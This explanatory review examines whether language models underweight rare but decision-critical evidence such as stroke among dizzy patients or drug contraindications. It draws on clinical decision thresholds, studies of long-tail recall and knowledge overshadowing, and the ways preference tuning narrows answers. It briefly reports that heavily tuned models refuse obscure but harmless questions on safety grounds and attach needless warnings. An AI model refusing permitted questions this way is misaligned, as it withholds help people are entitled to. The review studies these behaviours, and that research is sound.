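# Do Language Models Underweight Rare but Decision-Critical Evidence?

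## What counts as rare but decision-critical evidence

Rare but decision-critical evidence is information that seldom occurs or seldom appears in writing but changes what someone should do. A side effect seen in one patient in a thousand can qualify, as can a single report that contradicts nineteen others. Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text, and frequent statements influence them most. It is still unclear whether this leads them to give rare evidence too little weight, and studies so far have found mixed results.

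When a person arrives at an emergency department feeling dizzy, the cause is usually something fairly harmless, often a disturbance of the inner ear. Occasionally it is a stroke, and then every hour of delay matters. *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 21 studies covering 158,583 dizzy patients and found that 5.5% had a stroke, with a lower share of 3.0% in the North American studies. An answer that never mentioned stroke would be right for about 97 of every 100 North American patients. It might still be a bad answer, depending on how much worse it is to miss a stroke than to check for one unnecessarily.

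### Three kinds of rarity

An event or condition is rare in the world when it seldom happens, as with stroke among dizzy patients. A fact is rare in text when it seldom appears in a model's training data, however often the thing itself happens. Evidence is outnumbered in the prompt when few of the documents given to the model contain it and the rest give different information or don't mention it. For example, one dissenting safety report in a folder of twenty is outnumbered even if it describes an everyday problem that thousands of web pages discuss.

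Events that are rare in the world are often common in text, a mismatch researchers call reporting bias. People leave out what everyone already knows and talk at length about what surprised them, so, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text over-represents unlikely events and under-represents likely ones. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats a standard example, that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

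Medical case records also overrepresent rare diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 10,374 patient records, 4,780 of which concern diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Specialists publish such cases because they are unusual, and they rarely publish cases of common conditions such as ordinary vertigo. By contrast, contraindications, the conditions that make a drug unsafe for a particular patient, can be common but underrepresented in text. Kidney disease is a common contraindication, for example, yet Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found in *LABEL* that Wikipedia and research abstracts name a drug's contraindications only about half as often as its approved uses, while official US drug labels name both about equally often.

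Any claim about causes must distinguish how rare a disease is among people from how rarely it appears in text. Most research on what models know about obscure subjects counts how often a subject appears in text, but Jiang and colleagues sorted diseases by how many people have them. Eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines ranked the right diagnosis first in roughly 40% of cases of the less rare diseases and in under 5% of cases of the rarest. The gap between individual diseases hardly shrank when the researchers compared diseases with similar text frequency, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out the obvious explanation, scarce training text. The models may lack exposure to the rarest diseases, or those diseases may be harder to diagnose for some other reason.

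### When a rare fact should change the decision

Evidence is decision-critical if taking it into account changes which action is best. The idea is old in medicine. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, advises ordering a test only when its result could change the patient's management. Its example is a man with typical angina, whose chance of coronary artery disease is 90% before an exercise test. An abnormal result raises that to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would treat him in either case, so the result is informative but not decision-critical.

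What makes the difference is an action threshold. Pauker and Kassirer worked out its best-known medical form, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out step by step. Let p be the probability of the danger. If the danger is real, acting brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If it is not, acting brings a needless harm H. Acting is the better choice when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

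p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives p > 1/(1 + B/H). The ratio B/H, written R, is how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. So the rule is to act when p exceeds 1/(1 + R).

We can apply it to 1,000 dizzy patients with a 3% chance of stroke, of whom 30 have a stroke and 970 do not. We count each false alarm as one unit of loss and each missed stroke as R units.

| | R = 50 | R = 10 |
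|---|---|---|
| Action threshold, 1/(1 + R) | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Cost of acting on nobody (30 missed strokes) | 1,500 | 300 |
| Cost of acting on everybody (970 false alarms) | 970 | 970 |
| Better choice at a 3% risk | Act | Do not act |

The two columns describe the same patients and medical facts, and differ only in how bad each outcome is judged to be. The better choice changes when R passes about 32.

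No medical fact settles what R should be. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, asked 313 Dutch family doctors how many unnecessary referrals they would accept for each patient who turned out to have acute coronary syndrome, a heart attack or the threat of one. The commonest answer was 10 to 25, which 26% of them gave; 21% said 5 to 10 and 19% said 25 to 50. Read as cost ratios, those answers imply thresholds anywhere from about 17% down to 2%. (The reading is loose, since the doctors were describing an average over all their referrals and the threshold concerns the borderline patient.)

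The ratio also depends on the action being considered. For further testing of possible acute coronary syndrome, *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* arrived at a threshold of 2.0%, equivalent to a ratio of 49. Blood thinners are riskier than a test. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* reports that when the definitive scan for a suspected clot in the lung is impossible, many physicians would start blood thinners at a probability of 5 to 10%, which corresponds to a ratio between 9 and 19. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test.

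The probability can be as uncertain as the cost ratio. Lin and colleagues found a stroke rate of 10.5% in European studies, which would justify acting even at R = 10. The rate was 24% in two small studies that gave every patient an MRI scan, but 2.4% in studies that relied on discharge codes. The two MRI studies had only 210 patients in total, so the evidence for the higher figure is weak, but the gap suggests that strokes seem rare partly because some are missed when patients aren't routinely scanned.

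A finding can then move a patient across the threshold. Suppose a sign on examination is five times as common in dizzy patients with a stroke as in those without. By Bayes' theorem, it raises the chance of stroke from 3% to about 13%. At R = 10 the sign is decision-critical, because it takes the chance from below the threshold to above it. At R = 50 it changes nothing, because the doctor should already have acted at 3%. A decision-critical finding would then be one that lowered the chance below 2%. Whether a finding is decision-critical therefore depends on the starting probability and the costs.

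Leaving out a rare item is therefore sometimes right. A danger can also be worth mentioning when it is too unlikely to act on. A 3% risk may not justify a scan but may still justify a sentence about which new symptoms should bring the patient back, since that takes only a few seconds to read. But an answer that lists every one-in-a-thousand possibility makes the important one hard to find. "Omission" here therefore means leaving out something the answer needed, and a fair test has to establish that need before it counts an error.

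The threshold model works as a standard for judging a recommendation, provided whoever applies it states the cost ratio, but doctors seldom reason this way. Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that clinicians have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from those they follow in practice. This is a reason to doubt that the model describes how doctors decide.

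### How a model learns and answers

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely written facts, explains why models learn these facts poorly in pretraining. The average adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, and adjustments from more common material can later overwrite it. A generic continuation can also be the safer prediction. If most sentences about a drug go on to describe what it treats, predicting that will usually be correct.

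Preference tuning comes afterwards. People, or a reward model trained on their ratings, compare or rate answers, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Badhe and colleagues argue that this stage can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions or to settle into a generic style that drops unusual specifics. Their survey collects mechanisms that other researchers have proposed, and a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a measured effect on how models handle decision-critical facts.

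A language model produces its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. Many systems discard the least likely candidates, which may include the right word for a rare fact. In a closed-book answer, the model uses only what it learned in training. If the user or a search system places documents in the prompt, the model can also use facts it did not learn in training.

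Many current models write out intermediate steps, usually called thinking, before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking helps models recall plain facts, though one would expect it to help mainly with puzzles. On simple questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not reliably produce straight away.

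### Five places where evidence can drop out

A model might recommend rest to the dizzy patient without mentioning stroke, or mention stroke and still recommend rest. The evidence could have been lost at any of five points, and a different kind of study tests each one.

1. The model never encoded the fact. "Encoded" means stored in the model, as shown when it completes the fact in a context like the one it was trained on. Calderon and colleagues test this by supplying a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the fact and asking the model to continue.
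2. The model encoded the fact but does not recall it, which is to say that it fails to produce the fact when someone asks an ordinary question. Closed-book questions about facts that have already passed the completion test isolate this failure.
3. Other documents outweigh the evidence. Here experimenters put one document that carries it among others that contradict it or ignore it, then vary their number or order and watch whether the answer changes.
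4. The model leaves the item out of its answer, though it would have produced it if asked directly. Researchers compare free-written answers with a list of what belongs there. The recall rate is the share of the listed items that appear, and precision is the share of the items in the answer that belong there.
5. The answer mentions the danger and the recommendation ignores it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separate the two by asking for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another.

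A bare omission fits several of these. A benchmark that records only that the answer lacked the word "stroke" does not show whether the model failed to store the fact or tends to write short answers. More training text about the subject might fix the first problem but not the second. Infrequent mention in training text should mainly cause failures to encode or recall. Preference tuning is the more likely cause when a model can state a danger on request but otherwise omits or disregards it, and comparing the same model before and after tuning would test this directly.

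### The opposite possibility: models that over-warn

Some of the same mechanisms could also cause too much alarm. *Event knowledge in large language models* raises the possibility that if text over-represents unusual events, a model trained on it may treat unlikely things as likely. Preference tuning might also contribute, since Badhe and colleagues cite findings that heavily tuned models refuse obscure but harmless questions on safety grounds. Default caution varies widely between systems. In the cases that Yamin and colleagues analysed, one consumer health tool missed about half of the emergencies, while other models caught at least 94% and sent 12 to 28% of the non-emergencies to hospital.

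The same model can both underweight rare evidence and warn too much. It might attach "see a doctor" to every answer and still omit the one warning that applied to the person asking. Such a model would look careful if we only counted its warnings. Tail sensitivity is a better measure. It is how far a model's answers and recommendations respond to rare evidence that matters, without responding to rare evidence that does not. A model that sent every dizzy patient to hospital would catch every stroke among them, but its recommendations would have no tail sensitivity because no finding could change them.

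## Tests of what models recall from training

Tests since 2022 have consistently found that language models answering factual questions without documents do worse on facts that are rare in text, but the likely reason has changed. Older and smaller models mostly never encoded the rare facts. The largest models of late 2025 had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers tested, including the obscure ones, but often failed to recall the obscure ones when asked. Models may still not have encoded facts that seldom appear in encyclopedias, such as who must not take a particular drug.

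### Why next-word prediction favours frequent facts

Pretraining scores each prediction by its loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 90% and about 3 when p is 5%. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss over all the training text, so a fact that appears in more sentences affects training more.

Suppose one fact about a drug appears in 10,000 sentences and another in 10, and the model gives the right word a probability of 90% for the common fact and 5% for the rare one. The common fact contributes about 1,050 to the total loss, and the rare one about 30. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by improving the model's predictions of the common fact, which are already good, than by teaching it the rare one. The loss gives the rare fact no extra weight, even if knowing it could keep a patient out of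 hospital.

Models can still learn rare facts. As the probability a model gives a common fact approaches 100%, the loss on that fact shrinks towards zero, and rare facts make up more of the loss that training can still reduce. How well the model learns them depends on its size, the length of training and how often the rare text is repeated.

### Counting how often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two standard question collections. For a question about the city where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with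 about 10,000. The count is rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled from those counted as relevant contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about obscure subjects don't seem to be inherently harder. In a test by Kandpal and colleagues, human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after removing about 30% of the text to exclude every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first run, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the model already did badly on them. The experiment is good evidence that recall depends on how much relevant text there is, but it doesn't show how many extra mentions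 a rare fact would need.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They generated about 14,000 questions on subjects of widely varying popularity and tested ten models on them. Larger models scored higher overall, but most of the improvement came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues estimated from a trend in their own data that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well, assuming that later models would differ from BLOOM only in size.

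Page views measure how many people read an article, which may differ from how often its subject appears in a model's training text. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained their own models on English Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and things it mentions, even where the text only says "the team" or "he". This let them count the passages in which a question's subject and answer appeared together, and that count tracked the models' accuracy better than page views did. If page views are a noisy measure of frequency, studies that rely on them may understate how much frequency matters.

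All of these models trained on the same text, so Gottesman and colleagues could also isolate the effect of size. Going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts found in at least 100 passages but did little for facts found in fewer. Frequency did not fully determine what a model retained, however. From one training snapshot to another, the largest model forgot roughly 5% of the facts it had just seen more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those it had seen ten times or fewer. These models are tiny by current standards and answered only about 7% of the questions from Mallen and colleagues correctly.

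### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right, and a language model judged whether it was on topic. Multiplying the two scores gives a quality between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted a curve to the results of 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

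quality = σ(α log₁₀ N + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of papers on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fitted constants are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. The ratio of β to α implies that a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many papers. Extra papers raise quality most in the middle of the curve. A tenfold increase in papers adds about 0.11 at a quality of 0.5 and about 0.03 at 0.9.

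The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 percentage points. Some of the rest comes from differences in training, since models of the same size differed in quality by as much as 0.23.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Facts that appear often in training leave a stronger signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. If this is right, larger models should also recall less-cited papers, and they do. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. However, the explanation only motivates the formula, and other mechanisms could produce a similar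 curve.

The gap remains wide in very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (Putting their rounded constants into the formula gives nearer 33 trillion, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.)

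Some of the apparent effect of frequency may reflect difficulty instead, because topics with more papers also have more correct answers. A model asked for ten papers can choose from 1.2 million on climate change but only 32 on rural school dropout. The study is also observational and covers only references. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other authors validated it and found that it agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings.

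### When a frequent fact displaces a rare one

A model that has seen two related facts in training may give the common one when the question calls for the rare one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, the thought experiment in which a cat's survival depends on a random event. The model correctly answered 0% when a short question asked for the chance of finding the cat alive. When the question listed everything in the box, including the dead cat, the model answered 50%, which is the answer to the famous version of the puzzle, where the cat is alive when it goes in.

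To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on pairs of facts with similar wording and different answers. One training set contains five invented events that took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. Every question asks where an event happened, so the model can identify the right city only from the description of the event. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" to the question about the Istanbul event.

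Let m be the number of training statements that support the common answer and n the number that support the rare one. Their ratio, P = m/n, is the relative popularity of the common fact. The error measure R is also a ratio. Its numerator is the share of rare-fact questions to which the model gives the common answer, and its denominator is the share of common-fact questions that it answers correctly. If a model says "Dubai" to 45% of the Istanbul questions and 90% of the Dubai questions, R is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of P:

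R(P) = a log(P/Pc)

The constant a sets how steeply the errors rise, and Pc is the popularity ratio at which the fitted line reaches zero. In the Dubai example P is 5, so R = a × log(5/Pc). The researchers plot the fitted line but don't print values for a and Pc. Under the law, doubling the Dubai statements from five to ten adds a × log 2 to R. Going from 50 to 100 adds the same amount but takes 50 new statements instead of five.

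Adding a second Istanbul statement halves P, so it should reduce errors as much as deleting half the Dubai statements, or 50 of them at a ratio of 100:1. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add neglected warnings to training text, but the law can't hold at every ratio. The predicted error rate falls below zero when P is smaller than Pc, and when P is large enough, it exceeds the error rate of a model that always gives the common answer. Zhang and colleagues tested ratios between 2:1 and 100:1.

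They fitted the law to models trained from scratch on meaningless strings, where they could control every count. They then used it to predict the errors of existing models after further training on invented facts in ordinary English, and the predictions were off by 8% on average. There is less evidence from natural training text. They asked OLMo, a model with public training data, who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it answered Albert Einstein. Yet affirmative statements outnumbered negative ones in the relevant text by only about 1.6 to one. This was one of five such prompts, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

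Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models made more of these errors. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked overshadowing during training. In models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the error rate rose to nearly 100%, stayed there for a while and then fell. Larger models peaked and recovered sooner, so whether size appears to help or hurt depends on when in training the errors are measured.

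Huang and colleagues attribute the recovery to a change in which facts contribute most to the loss. Early in training, most of the loss comes from common facts. Once the model has learned them, rare facts account for a growing share, and training starts to correct the errors on those. However, recovery took repeated passes through a small dataset and was slower with a larger one. A model that sees a warning once or twice in trillions of words may never reach the stage where training corrects its errors on rare facts.

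Drug facts meet the conditions for overshadowing. Sentences about what a drug treats and sentences about who must avoid it share the drug's name and much of their wording, and those about treatment are more common. It is reasonable to expect a model to confuse the two, but neither group tested this.

### When sources disagree

Disagreements between real sources offer a less artificial test. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicting statements about the same fact in the kind of web pages that developers usually filter out of training data. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported more than one answer. For example, some pages say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. They asked 32 models these questions without providing any documents and checked whether each answer included all the verified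 accounts.

The best model, Kimi-K3, answered 52.4% of the questions completely, gave only some of the accounts for 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. In the Qwen3.5 family, complete answers rose from 2% to 32% and partial answers from 17% to 59% as model size increased from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Larger models were much more likely to recall something about the subject, but they usually gave only one side of it.

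Pan and colleagues then counted the web documents that supported each account. When more documents supported the common account, models tended to fail outright less often but give more one-sided answers. An increase of one standard deviation in documents supporting the rarer account was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of complete answers. The total amount written about a subject therefore seems to matter less than how much of it mentions the minority view. The counts come from a public web collection, not the models' own training data, which most developers do not disclose.

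Models sometimes leave out an account they can recall. In some of the study's cases, a model gave both accounts with thinking turned off, but with thinking turned on, it treated one as the consensus and omitted the other. Thinking helped large models more often than it hurt them, and it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's complete answers by 14 points, but the two smallest Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with it.

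These omissions also may not matter much. Few decisions depend on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August, and some minority accounts are probably mistakes that spread, which a model can reasonably leave out. The results would be more relevant to decision-critical evidence if the questions concerned disputed drug risks, where leaving out the minority account could change what someone does.

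### Facts that a model has encoded but fails to produce

None of these studies separates facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't produce. Calderon and colleagues built their completion test to make this distinction. In the test, the model continues an interrupted Wikipedia passage. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, with eight attempts at each question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually got it right in at least one of two tasks, continuing the passage or answering a question placed at the end of it.

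The standard for recall was stricter. The model had to do well on four separate questions that came without the passage. Two asked for the fact in the direction in which Wikipedia states it, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. To compare popular facts with rare ones, the researchers took the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and the least viewed fifth. The results for Gemini-3-Pro were:

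| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model had encoded and could recall without thinking, which was about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Encoding the rare facts as reliably as the popular ones would have narrowed this 24-point gap by only about 3 points, so nearly all of it came from failures of recall.

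More training text or more parameters would do little for a fact that the model has already encoded. Thinking recovers many such facts, and it seems to work by helping the model reach what it has encoded, since it recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that had failed the completion test, far below its success rate with encoded ones. But thinking can help only if a person asks about the fact or something close to it. Someone who asks which antibiotic treats an infection may not know that a muscle disease is relevant, and the model may never look for the warning.

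Smaller models encode fewer of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of them, and the one with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. The older explanation, that rare facts are missing from the model, still fits models of this size.

The figures for large models should also be read with caution. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions, so part of the gap between the two rates comes from the definitions. That alone can't explain why rare facts do so much worse than popular ones under the same definition, although a stricter standard may widen the difference. Page views are again the stand-in for rarity, and even the least viewed Wikipedia article belongs to a source that developers are likely to include and often repeat in training. A warning that appears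 only in the middle of a drug leaflet may be far rarer in text than anything Calderon and colleagues tested.

The researchers also found that recall depends on the form of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the direction Wikipedia states them and 74% in reverse. When they offered a list of possible answers, the reverse questions were no harder for the models than the direct ones. A model can therefore get credit on a multiple-choice test for facts it would not produce in ordinary conversation.

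### Drug uses and contraindications

Most of these tests compare famous subjects with obscure ones, but a famous drug may have a contraindication that is rarely mentioned in text. Ciprofloxacin, for example, is a very common antibiotic, and people with the muscle-weakening disease myasthenia gravis must not take it. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared approved uses with contraindications of the same drug. For each of 574 drugs, they took three of each from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases. They searched for the name of each disease in the drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 research abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical papers. For the 472 drugs that had an official label from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they searched that too.

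| Text searched | Uses named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that the text names a drug's use with the odds that it names a contraindication. A ratio of 1 means the text names both equally often. Half of the PubMed abstracts came from searches for adverse effects and contraindications, so the choice of papers doesn't fully explain the gap there. The near-equal figures for the FDA label suggest that contraindications are known well enough to be written down. Encyclopedia editors and researchers mostly write about what a drug is for, while manufacturers have to list who should avoid it.

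Even the labels seem to mention fewer than a quarter of the facts, largely because the matching is strict. If PrimeKG lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis" and a label says "myasthenia gravis", that counts as a miss. PrimeKG also records about three times as many contraindications as uses, and no short article could list them all. Rayeed and colleagues adjusted for this, and the gap in Wikipedia and PubMed remained. It was widest for drugs with only a few recorded facts of each kind.

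The researchers then tested how well language models had learned the same kinds of facts by giving Qwen2.5 models of five sizes a drug and five diseases to choose from, without any documents. Accuracy on uses rose by 18.3 points, from 31.5% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% for the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications rose by 5.0 points and never exceeded 27%, where guessing would score 20%. The gap persisted in two other model families and when the wrong answers were more closely related diseases. Some models mostly chose a wrong disease, while others usually made the much safer error of choosing the option "not enough information".

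Scarce training text is a plausible cause of poor recall. The models did best on approved uses, next best on off-label uses (those that doctors prescribe without formal approval) and worst on contraindications, and Wikipedia and PubMed mention the three kinds of fact in that same order, from most to least often. But this is only a correlation, because Rayeed and colleagues could not search the Qwen models' training data. A simple count of mentions also does not explain why, among facts that Wikipedia mentions, the largest model got 84% of the uses right but only 40% of the contraindications. That group contained just 40 contraindications, and the uses may appear in many more places besides Wikipedia. Still, one mention in a long list of warnings is evidently not enough for the model to recall a contraindication reliably. The researchers propose a more direct test, which would count how often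 each fact appears in the training data of an open model such as OLMo-2.

The small size of the models is a bigger limitation. Calderon and colleagues found that encoding improves greatly from small models to the largest ones, so the near-chance scores at 14 billion parameters may not hold for larger models. But they tested only facts from Wikipedia, which omits most contraindications, so their results can't establish whether larger models would do better on these warnings. Multiple choice probably overstates how well the models recall warnings, and free-written side-effect lists and rare-disease diagnoses are harder tests.

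Rayeed and colleagues also tested whether the models handle warnings badly even when they can read them, by adding a passage from Wikipedia or PubMed to each question. When the passage named the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that models use a stated contraindication as well as a stated use. The gains support this, but accuracy on contraindications started much lower and did not catch up. When the models were given a passage from an FDA label, and that label stated the answer, they chose correctly on 56% of contraindication questions and 88% of use questions.

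The recommendation is to send safety questions to official drug labels and structured drug databases, and to use general text for questions about uses. The search has to cover the whole label because the "Contraindications" section listed only 2.6% of the contraindications. Many of the relevant statements are under boxed warnings, precautions or advice for particular patient groups. The system should then check that the passage it found names the patient's condition, and decline to answer from it if it doesn't.

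Rayeed and colleagues tested only the first step, replacing the general passage with one from the label. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points on the 135 contraindication questions whose answer the label stated and fell by 4.9 points on the other 211. The average gain across all 346 questions was only about 3 points, so most of the benefit depends on finding a label that names the condition and recognising when the label does not.

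## Models compared before and after preference tuning

Language models give less varied answers after tuning, and preference tuning is one of the causes. It is much less clear whether tuned models also omit rare evidence more often. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may still include every necessary warning, and most comparisons of models before and after tuning have measured how varied the answers are, not whether they include those warnings.

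### How a modest preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. In theory, the standard method of preference tuning produces a model that gives A about 98% of the time, rather than about 60%. This follows from a result that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

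The method starts by turning the raters' choices into scores. A reward model gives each answer a reward r, and training sets the gap between the two rewards to match p, the share of raters who prefer A:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Rearranging gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)). For a 60/40 split the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Tuning then adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

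average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The KL penalty keeps the model close to what it learned earlier, and β sets the penalty's weight.

At the best balance, moving a little more probability from B to A would add exactly as much penalty as reward. If π₀ is an answer's probability in the starting model and π its probability in the tuned one, that condition is:

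r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Substituting the reward gap and rearranging gives the tuned model's odds:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

After tuning, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. If two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first, then with β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the first answer gets about 98%. With β = 1 it would get 60%. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

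Now suppose that one answer mentions a rare danger and the other does not. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities for the answer with the warning:

| Raters who prefer the answer with the warning | If it starts at 10% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86.5% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Tuning can therefore make a rare warning common or nearly eliminate it, depending on a fairly small shift in raters' preferences. An answer that starts out rare is at a disadvantage, but it overcomes this if a modest majority of raters prefer it.

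The formula describes an ideal end point that real training doesn't reach, and a real model chooses among vast numbers of possible answers. Favouring the majority can also be sensible. Slocum and colleagues trained on a preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error, which a majority vote would remove. But the formula treats a well-informed minority the same as a careless one. If only the few raters with medical training see why a warning matters, tuning will tend to remove the warning.

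Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two so that developers can control the variety of outputs separately from closeness to the starting model. On hard school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, a model tuned this way beat one tuned the usual way by 10%. Increasing variety too much lowered quality.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions where people's values differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. The models increasingly chose that side by default, even on topics absent from training. They also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when told to. A weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model made this worse.

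Most failures occurred because the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view; only a small share looked like refusals. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability without changing the default much. This suggests that asking a model for the other view may not always recover dissenting evidence. However, the researchers deliberately made the training one-sided to isolate the effect, and commercial models learn from a much broader mixture.

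### Do raters prefer familiar answers?

Preference tuning magnifies what raters prefer, so a slight dislike of unusual answers could have a large effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have this dislike, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. Raters might therefore favour familiar text even when it is no more accurate.

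To measure how typical an answer is, the researchers used the probability that an untuned model gives its text. They then wrote the reward for an answer y as:

r(y) = true usefulness + α × ln π₀(y)

If α is above zero, raters favour typical answers over equally useful but less typical ones. Tuning on this reward makes the probability of each answer in a group of equally useful answers proportional to π₀^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Because γ is greater than 1, common answers in the group become more common and rare ones become rarer.

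The main experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality with two large untuned models. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful (odds of 1.42 to 1 by one model's measure and 1.47 to 1 by the other's).

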